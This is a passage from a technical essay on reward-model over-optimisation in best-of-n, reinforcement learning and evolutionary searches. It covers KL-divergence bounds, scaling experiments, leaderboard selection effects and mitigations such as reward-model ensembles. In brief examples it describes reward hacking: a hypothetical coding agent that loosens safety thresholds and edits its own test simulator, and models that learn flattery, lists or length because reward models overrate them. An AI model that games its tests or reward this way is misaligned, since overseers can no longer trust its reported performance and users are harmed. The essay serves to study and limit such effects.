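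When the error in the score has a heavy tail, moderate selection can still improve quality. The gain disappears only under extreme selection, and even then the winner's expected quality is no lower than a random candidate's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They find that the tail of the mismatch between goal and measure determines which form applies.

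Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores from the larger model. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but it was too improbable to offer an easy way to raise the average score.

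This is somewhat reassuring, but the tests covered only two reward models and could not check every possible text. They also measured individual responses, whereas a population search averages scores over many prompts. Averaging dilutes isolated errors. With 200 prompts, one response would have to be overrated by 200 points to raise a candidate's mean by 1 point. But averaging does not dilute the error if the reward model overrates a trait that appears in every response.

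### Candidates unlike the training data

Gao and colleagues thought the fall in their experiments came mostly from extremal effects, in which optimisation moves responses out of the range the reward model learned from. They suggested length as an example, since longer answers might be better within the lengths seen in training but not beyond them.

In this invented example, candidates vary in a single trait, x, the amount of detail in their answers. True quality is 2x − x², which peaks at x = 1. The annotators compared only answers with x between 0 and 0.5, where quality rises almost in a straight line, so the reward model learned a score of 1.5x.

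| Detail (x) | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −3 |

The reward model is nearly perfect on the answers it learned from, and a test set from the same range would not reveal the problem. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate from the first population is also safe if every candidate has x below 0.5. But a search that repeatedly mutates the winner will continue past x = 1, because increasing x still raises the score. Unlike independent heavy-tailed error, this kind of error can make quality far worse than at the start.

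Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, meaning that the relationship was always curved but the data was too narrow to show it. They distinguish it from a change of regime, where a different process takes over beyond some point. If a merged model stopped writing coherent text, that would be a change of regime, and no amount of data about coherent text would enable the reward model to score the output reliably.

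### When a higher score costs quality

The normal model assumed that error and quality are independent. If they have a correlation of ρ, the expected quality of a candidate with score p becomes

p × (σ_Q² + ρσ_Qσ_E) / (σ_Q² + σ_E² + 2ρσ_Qσ_E)

The multiplier is negative when ρσ_E is below −σ_Q. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, error has a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them is −0.6, the best-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected quality of −0.31, which is worse than a random choice. All the distributions here are normal, so selection can lower expected quality even without heavy tails.

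A developer could detect such a proxy at the start of the search by having people judge a sample of the candidates, since it would already tend to favor the ones they rated lower. The problem is harder to detect if the correlation turns negative only during the search. Suppose answers have a 300-word limit and the reward model overrates compliments. While its answers are short, a candidate can add compliments without removing anything useful. Once they reach 300 words, each added compliment replaces something useful, so the score can rise while quality falls.

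Kwa and colleagues favour this kind of explanation for the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Since open reward models appear to have light tails, Kwa and colleagues suspect that high-error responses have features people dislike. This is compatible with an extremal effect, because error and quality might start to conflict only outside the training data.

Kwa and colleagues also show that the assumption that error is independent of quality is hard to weaken. In their example, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates with a quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, yet extreme selection no longer finds excellent candidates, because mediocre candidates with large errors far outnumber them among the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues say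 expected quality approaches 0 as selection becomes more extreme. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because candidates at the top of the mediocre range need the least error to reach a high score, but in both cases expected quality stops growing.

### How far best-of-n shifts a distribution

The risk that candidates fall outside the reward model's training data depends on how far selection moves them. For a single choice, the KL divergence given earlier, ln n − (n − 1)/n, has a short derivation.

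Let u be the share of all possible draws that score lower than a particular one. With no ties, that draw wins if it appears in any of the n places and the other n − 1 draws all score lower. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by n u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) E[ln u]

The winner's u is below t only if all n draws are, which has probability tⁿ. It follows that −ln u has an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, so E[ln u] = −1/n and

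KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Ties make the true divergence smaller than the formula gives. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the formula is only an upper bound, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. Their example is a model with two equally likely responses that score 0 and 1. Selection can at most double the probability of the better response, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 2.05 nats for 20 draws.

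Drawing the same response twice also counts as a tie. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 20 draws and a δ of one in a million, the error is less than 0.001 nats. The formula is therefore almost exact for long answers but can be far too high for one-word answers.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extends the bound to continuous outcomes, which include model weights. He also shows that if the scores' tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the mean score can rise by at most

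σ √(2 KL)

where σ is the standard deviation for a normal distribution. Choosing the best of 20 can therefore raise the mean by no more than 2.02 standard deviations, and the actual rise for normal scores is 1.87.

### Fifty generations

A search selects a winner in every generation. Suppose it makes 20 independent mutants of one parent each time and keeps the mutant with the highest score. The bound below is an original calculation, not a published result.

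Compare the search with a process that makes the same mutants but keeps one at random. Given the same parent, selection shifts the distribution of the next parent by at most ln 20 − 19/20, or about 2.05 nats. The chain rule for KL divergence, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, also use in their proofs, adds these steps into a divergence for the whole line of descent. After 50 generations the total is at most

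50 × 2.05 ≈ 102 nats

The final candidate is one part of that line, and ignoring the rest cannot increase the divergence, so 102 nats is also an upper bound on how far selection has shifted the distribution of final candidates.

The actual shift can be much smaller than the bound. If each mutation replaced the candidate with a new random one, earlier selections would have no effect, and the final shift would be 2.05 nats after any number of generations. If instead a candidate's score is one number and each mutation adds an independent normal step with a standard deviation of 1, the final shift is about 87 nats, close to the bound.

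The additive case also shows how much repetition matters. Both procedures below score 1,000 candidates in total.

| Procedure | Bound on KL | Mean score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random mutations in each of 1,000 separate lines, then one choice | 5.9 nats | 23 |
| 50 generations, best of 20 each time | 102 nats | 93 |

Without selection, 50 mutations would give the scores a standard deviation of about 7. The repeated search ends about 13 of these standard deviations above the mean. A developer would need roughly 10⁴⁵ candidates to reach 102 nats with a single choice.

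The bound applies to the probability of finding a candidate, not to how far the candidate's text moves from the starting model's, so a developer has to measure the change in text separately. One mutation could break a model so badly that it writes only nonsense, and picking that mutant from 20 candidates would still add at most 2.05 nats. Fifty mutations to unused parts of a program might not change its text at all.

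A small divergence in text doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose the reward model overrates a certain response by 10,000 points, and the starting model writes it once in a million times while the final model writes it once in a thousand. The divergence is only about 0.006 nats, but the average score rises by about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever scores are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

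### One choice and a long search

Choosing the best of ten trained systems shifts the distribution by at most 1.4 nats. The choice can favour an overrated system only if that system is already among the ten, and people can test all ten before anyone deploys the winner. If the reward model was trained on responses from similar systems, its scores are also likely to be about as accurate for the winner as they were in its own tests.

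A long search builds new candidates from earlier winners, so it accumulates errors as well as improvements. If quality and error contributed equally to each step in the additive example, about half of the final score of 93 would be real quality. But this estimate assumes the reward model is as accurate 13 standard deviations from the start as it was at the start, where the annotators made their comparisons.

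Aouad and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that the comparisons will run out. In their model, every response has an independent, normally distributed quality, and the developer has M comparisons. A response that appears in no comparison has an average expected quality, so the data can help only with the 2M or fewer responses that do appear. The gain in true quality is then at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

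where K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of responses relevant to a prompt. With 90,000 comparisons and p at its maximum of 1, the logarithm is about 12. Moving further than 12 nats from the starting point cannot raise this limit, and the 50-generation search may move up to 102.

The comparison is rough because the model concerns responses to a prompt, while a search selects whole systems, and because a real reward model can also learn something about responses that resemble those in its data. But the number of useful nats grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data adds about 2.3 nats, slightly more than one generation of choosing the best of 20 uses.

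## What experiments show when selection is pushed hard

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in 2022 by selecting harder and harder on a proxy while tracking the score from their gold model. Later studies have copied their design.

### How the gold score rises and falls

A GPT-3-style language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response it scored higher as the preferred one. The researchers trained proxies of different sizes on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They used each proxy for best-of-n selection and for PPO training, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

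With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have had no sign that the gold score was falling.

Two simple formulas fitted the gain in the gold score, R. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset that gain. Both coefficients depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

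The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at

d = α/(2β), where KL = α²/(4β²) and R = α²/(4β)

The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

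The table uses invented coefficients that give both methods a peak gain of about 1. They are α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.42 and β = 0.14 for reinforcement learning.

| KL in nats | Responses needed for best-of-n | Best-of-n gain | Reinforcement-learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.90 |
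| 55 | out of reach | – | 1.03 |
| 403 | out of reach | – | 0.00 |

A more robust reward model lets a developer safely compare far more candidates. Halving β in the best-of-n example doubles the peak gain and moves the peak from 4 nats to 16, or from 150 responses to 24 million.

In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model got larger. Training the proxy on more comparisons also led to higher gold scores. Proxies with the same error on the test comparisons seemed about equally robust to best-of-1,000 selection, whether their accuracy came from size or from data, although Gao and colleagues consider this evidence weak.

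### Why KL divergence is a poor yardstick across methods

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also far more to lower it. Best-of-n only selects from the initial model's outputs, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

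Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard two methods optimise. Some changes to a model alter its text without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can matter a lot. Plotting gold scores against proxy scores makes the two methods look more alike. On that plot, reinforcement learning has the larger gap between proxy and gold at first, but peaks at a higher gold score.

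In these experiments, adding a KL penalty to the reward raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it had the same effect on quality as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Starting from a better model didn't prevent over-optimisation either. A 6-billion-parameter language model began with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly as large.

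New comparisons should help more. If developers stop k times at equal distances and train a new reward model each time, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. In the table's example, four rounds would raise the gain at 55 nats from 1.03 to 2.47. These gains are calculated, not measured, and they assume that α and β stay the same in every round and the distances d add up.

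The gold model also limits what the study can show. It has the same architecture as the proxies, so it may share errors with them that people would notice. The design also leaves out the mistakes that human annotators make, such as choosing a response that only looks correct.

### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the best stopping point depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and an allowed KL divergence of K, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

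√(min{log M, K})

If K is smaller than log M, the developer has stopped before using all the information in the comparisons. Selecting harder brings no further gain once K exceeds log M, and it risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues prove both the upper limit described earlier and that a developer can get close to it. One way to use M comparisons is to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them completely. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks about 775 responses. If all of them suit the prompt and their quality is normally distributed, the best lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with an upper limit of 5.2 for the same number of comparisons. Noisy annotators change the constants but not the general form, because mistakes average out over the many comparisons involving each response.

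The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the upper limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users. They paired the responses into up to 300,000 comparisons, which a 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, the researchers ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each (about 8 nats) and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

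The experiments also tested exponential tilting, which weights each response by e raised to a multiple of its proxy score and approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In some runs, noise flipped about a third of the labels. For four of the ten settings, the table shows how much of the variation in peak gold score each of four formulas explained, with 1 being a perfect fit.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
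|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. They barely distinguish √log M from log M, because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. The difference between them was statistically significant for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but not for the smallest proxy.

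The practical advice is to let K grow with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. For a single choice among n candidates, K is about ln n − 1 when n is large, so n can grow as a power of M. The upper limit would allow n to grow in proportion to M, while the ranking method only supports growth in proportion to √M. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons could therefore justify choosing among roughly three to ten times as many responses.

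The rule doesn't give an exact stopping point, because its constants depend on the task. In the experiment, the researchers found each peak using the gold score, which a developer doesn't have.

The experiment also differs from the theory, which assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses that nobody compared. The test prompts were all new, and none of their responses appeared in the training comparisons, so the theory, taken literally, would predict no gain. The measured gains must come from the reward model's ability to generalise, which the theory represents only by p, the share of responses relevant to a prompt. The good fit therefore supports the formula more strongly than the explanation behind it.

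Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, M, by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset therefore covered only two prompts, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied ones. On the four prompts they examined, the gold scores weren't normally distributed and leaned towards low scores. The researchers propose testing human preferences and actual training of the language model next.

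### When a strong optimiser does worse than random behaviour

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a similar selection problem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. Their agent understands its environment perfectly and acts to maximize its expected proxy score, which depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent reached it.

Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. An extremely capable robot that maximises a random score would rearrange the world to suit that score, and the result would almost certainly be terrible. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

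They then calculate how much information the proxy must contain about the designer's preferences to avoid catastrophe. In the simplest version of their model, outcomes are either safe or unsafe, and

information ≥ (1/a) × D(t, s)

where a is the probability that the agent can attain any particular outcome, s is the share of outcomes that are safe, and t is the required probability of a safe result. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses that come up heads with probabilities t and s.

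Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, the designer wants at least a 50% chance of a safe one, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. D is then about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

The number is so large because the designer has to specify the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable. In effect, the outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. Making the top-scoring outcome in each group safe often enough takes 2.3 bits per group.

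One example is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns a high score for few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It also edits the simulator that tests its code. A designer could forbid each trick after noticing it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even a little information about the designer's preferences is enough for some proxy to improve on uninformed behaviour, if optimisation is weak enough. This agrees with the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy and amount of optimisation exist.

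The catastrophe model differs from that of Aouad and colleagues mainly in what happens when the selector picks an option that nobody has judged. In their model, such a response has average quality, so picking it neither helps nor hurts. In the catastrophe model, a typical attainable outcome is far worse than ordinary behaviour, so a capable agent with a poor proxy does much worse than one that acts at random.

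Whether a population search can safely assume that candidates of unknown quality are average depends on what it is searching over. Responses sampled from a competent model are mostly acceptable, so picking one because of an error in its score does limited harm. The assumption is wrong for weights far from those of any trained model, which mostly produce nonsense, and for AI agents with access to real systems, which can do lasting damage.

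The catastrophe result is purely theoretical and rests on strong assumptions. It assumes the agent maximises the proxy exactly, whereas a search that keeps the best of 20 candidates only moves towards the maximum. The main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extension lets the proxy generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Real reward models generalise in messier ways, and Marklund and colleagues leave that case to future work.

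### Finding errors without gradients

Past work suggests that a search without gradients can find many of a reward model's errors, even though it cannot calculate which change would exploit them. In *Deep neural networks are easily fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved images that an image classifier labelled with high confidence, although people could not recognise anything in them. The search used the classifier's confidence as fitness, so it needed only the classifier's output. The images were unlike the photographs that a classifier learns from, which makes this an early case of selection pushing candidates outside the range of data on which a learned score was trained.

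Marklund and colleagues count these images among the benign examples of reward hacking. A strange picture harms nobody, but the same process could do harm if it selected a system that people use.

Diffusion models allow a more restricted version of this search. They turn random noise into pictures, so the noise can be the candidate. The search scores the pictures with a reward model and mutates the noise behind the best ones, while the diffusion model's weights stay fixed. Because the diffusion model draws every picture, unrecognisable images should be less common than when a search can set the pixels freely. The search could still produce ordinary-looking pictures with a feature that the reward model overrates, such as very bright colours. These are predictions based on how the search works, not experimental results.

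The subtler problem has already appeared in two cases. In the evolved stories, the judge's scores stopped tracking human ratings at the very top. ESSA achieved extra proxy score, but an independent judge detected no advantage from it.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

AI companies have also selected among real systems by a score fitted to human preferences. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to its users' votes, which gives each AI system a rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies had tested many unreleased variants there and published the rating of only the one they released. Meta tested 27 on the main leaderboard before it launched Llama 4, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025.

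A company that publishes only its highest rating benefits from the optimiser's curse, even if all its variants are identical. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

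LMArena's operators dispute how much this matters. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they point out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. They also object to a simulation in the paper. The paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while its main text gives about 50 from 20. The result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the operators say the researchers chose arbitrarily. The operators estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

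The two sides' measurements are compatible. The intervals for the identical copies were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. Two identical models would then differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so the test gives no evidence of anything beyond ordinary noise. But that noise is enough to produce the bias, since it would cause the higher-scoring of two identical copies to be overrated by about 6 points on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 by about 22.

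LMArena also argues that finding the best variant is a good use of the site. This is true to the extent that the variants really differ. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is 11, the best-scoring of 27 variants would appear about 30 points better than average, but about 13 of those points would be real and the rest would be luck.

The programmer Simon Willison thought the operators' first reply missed the main problem. In his view, if companies can test dozens of variants and keep the low scores secret, they have an incentive to game the ranking, and the public loses information about how well each company usually does.

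LMArena has since changed its rules somewhat. Its September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025) allows every company to test several unreleased variants, and marks a rating based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to limit the number of variants and publish every score. Their paper comes mostly from researchers at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena has its own reputation to protect.

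Collecting new votes corrects for luck but not for voters' tastes. If Chatbot Arena's users like longer or friendlier answers more than other people do, a variant chosen for its rating will keep that advantage in every new round of votes. Singh and colleagues tested for such an effect by fine-tuning models on different amounts of Arena data. Increasing the Arena share of the training data from 0 to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions similar to the site's, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human votes. The experiment also trained models on Arena data rather than selecting among variants by their ratings.

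Picking the best of 27 systems was mild selection, since it shifts the distribution by at most 2.3 nats. Selection would be stronger if a company used the votes on one set of variants to design the next, because its engineers would then do the work of mutation and crossover. Singh and colleagues could not measure this because they did not have the companies' records.

### What remains unmeasured over many generations

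No one seems to have published an experiment that evolves language models against a proxy for many generations and tracks a gold score throughout. Feng and colleagues ran searches of up to 50 rounds with a reward model, but scored the winners with the same method that guided the search. The ESSA experiment used an independent judge, but only for the final models.

The prediction that true quality will rise and then fall during a long evolutionary search is therefore an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, because best-of-n and reinforcement learning work very differently and both showed this pattern. The fall should also come sooner with a smaller reward model or fewer comparisons, since the reward model causes it, not the search method.

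The position of the peak can't be extrapolated in the same way, because the nats measure shifts in different distributions. Best-of-20 on each of 200 prompts shifts the responses by up to 2.05 nats per prompt, or 410 in total, whereas choosing the best of 20 systems on those 200 prompts shifts the distribution of systems by at most 2.05 nats in total. Putting the 102-nat bound for a 50-generation search into the formula d(α − βd) would therefore be a mistake. For the same reason, a developer can't use the rule of Aouad and colleagues to calculate a safe number of generations.

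It is also uncertain how much harder evolutionary search selects than best-of-n in practice. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search with language models using a fraction of the tokens. If so, inheritance sometimes adds little, and a long search may exploit the reward model less than expected from its number of generations. However, the paper compares token use and does not measure over-optimisation.

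Researchers could run the missing experiment by scoring every response in a population-based search with both a proxy and a gold model, then comparing the search with best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal proxy scores. People could judge a small sample from each generation to check the gold model. A search with 20 adapters, 200 prompts and 50 generations would need only 200,000 responses, about a fifth as many as Aouad and colleagues generated for their 128 test prompts.

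## How to limit over-optimisation in a population search

Nobody can yet predict the generation at which true quality will start to fall, so a developer needs safeguards that don't depend on knowing it. Some weaken the selection or make the fitness value harder to exploit. Others evaluate the survivors with data that wasn't used to select them.

### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. If one of them overrates a response and the others do not, their disagreement is a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of combining the scores:

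- Mean: the average of the scores.
- Worst case: the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted: the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

In this invented example, three reward models score two candidates on a common scale, and λ is 0.5.

| Candidate | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
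| A | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

Model 1 overrates A, so A wins on the mean, while the other two rules choose B. Under the worst-case rule, though, a single reward model can eliminate a good candidate by underrating it.

A search that uses several reward models can take the lowest score for each response and average those scores, or it can average each reward model's scores over all prompts and take the lowest average. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 2 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 2. The first method gives 0 and the second gives 1, because the first penalises disagreements that cancel out when scores are averaged over many prompts.

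As with worst-case fitness over prompts, the lowest score means little until the developer has dealt with the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did this during training in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls their average towards zero.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five proxy models in an experiment modelled on Gao and colleagues' experiment. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and the main proxies had 44 million parameters. All five members started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, so they differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

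The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. There was no over-optimisation when the ensemble's scores were combined with the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule, but taking their mean still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

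The two conservative rules worked less well with PPO, where they reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it until the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. PPO is probably the better guide to a population search, because both build each step on the results of the last.

Ensembles of four or five reward models did better than ensembles of three, and the results suggest little benefit from adding more. A search that generates 200,000 responses would need a million scores from five reward models. Ensembles need less compute if their members share most of their weights. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merged reward models, cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of separate final layers on a shared model. The paper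 also describes averaging the weights of several reward models, so that only one model has to be run.

### Errors that every member shares

Suppose a third candidate, C, flatters the user, and all three reward models overrate flattery. They give C scores of 1.2, 1.2 and 1.1. C beats B under both conservative rules because its scores are close together.

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for shared errors like this with real preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, for a total of 25 for each task and size. At 3 billion parameters, the 25 models had an average accuracy of 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

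Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n selection, summaries chosen by an ensemble from five pretraining runs beat the initial model's summaries 90% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the lowest score was generally worse.

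Reinforcement learning still exploited errors shared by every member of the ensemble. About 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data were lists, but about half of the model's responses were lists after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer claims that could be wrong.

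Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models' scores differ usefully for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but that the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data. A long search moves candidates into that region. An ensemble would then remove errors that differ between its members, while the errors they share continue to spread.

### Weaker selection

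The simplest way to reduce pressure is to use fewer candidates or generations. Choosing the best of 5 instead of the best of 20 lowers the bound on the shift in each generation from 2.05 nats to 0.81. It also lowers the expected gain in fitness from 1.87 standard deviations to 1.16, so genuine improvement slows too.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show how to calculate the best n if true scores are available for a sample of responses. First convert each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1, then estimate the average true quality at each percentile. Suppose this is

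quality = u − 0.5u²⁰

Quality rises with the proxy score up to about the 89th percentile and then falls, reaching 0.5 at the very top. The winner's percentile under best-of-n has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the average of uᵏ is n/(n + k) and the average quality of the winner is

n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 20)

| Responses | 1 | 8 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true quality | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

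The peak is at 8. Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm called HedgeTune that finds such peaks numerically.

They also state a theorem that average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, for any bounded true reward. This is correct if quality changes direction only once as the proxy score rises, but not in general. For example, adding 0.5u^10,000 to the quality formula represents a tiny group of excellent responses with the highest proxy scores. The average then peaks at 0.75 with 8 responses, falls to 0.54 with about 420, and climbs towards 1 after that. A fall in quality is therefore a good reason to stop, but it doesn't rule out that selecting harder could help.

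Soft best-of-n samples the same number of responses as ordinary best-of-n but chooses among them partly at random. It picks each response with a probability proportional to e^(tr), where r is the proxy score and t sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues used a proxy that mis-scored only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With a well-chosen t, soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 responses onward.

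*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes a pessimistic rule. It subtracts a cutoff from every score, sets negative results to zero and picks each candidate with a probability proportional to what remains of its score. The cutoff is the number that makes the average remainder equal to a chosen constant β. The table applies both rules to the first generation of the two-adapter example, where the five fitness values were 0.4, 1.1, 0.9, −0.2 and 0.3.

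| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, t = 1 | 16% | 33% | 27% | 9% | 15% |
| Soft, t = 5 | 2% | 71% | 26% | 0% | 1% |
| Pessimistic, β = 0.5 | 14% | 42% | 34% | 0% | 10% |
| Pessimistic, β = 0.1 | 0% | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so both rules suit reward models better than GENOME's lottery does. But with only five candidates, neither rule protects against one very large error. If the reward model gave B a score of 11, the soft rule with t = 1 and both pessimistic rules would choose B almost every time.

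The pessimistic rule helps when there are many draws. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the rule can make a response at most 11 times as probable as it is under the language model. Best-of-10,000 can make it up to 10,000 times as probable. Suppose the language model writes a particular overrated response once per million draws. Best-of-10,000 would select that response about 1% of the time, and the pessimistic rule would select it at most about 0.001% of the time.

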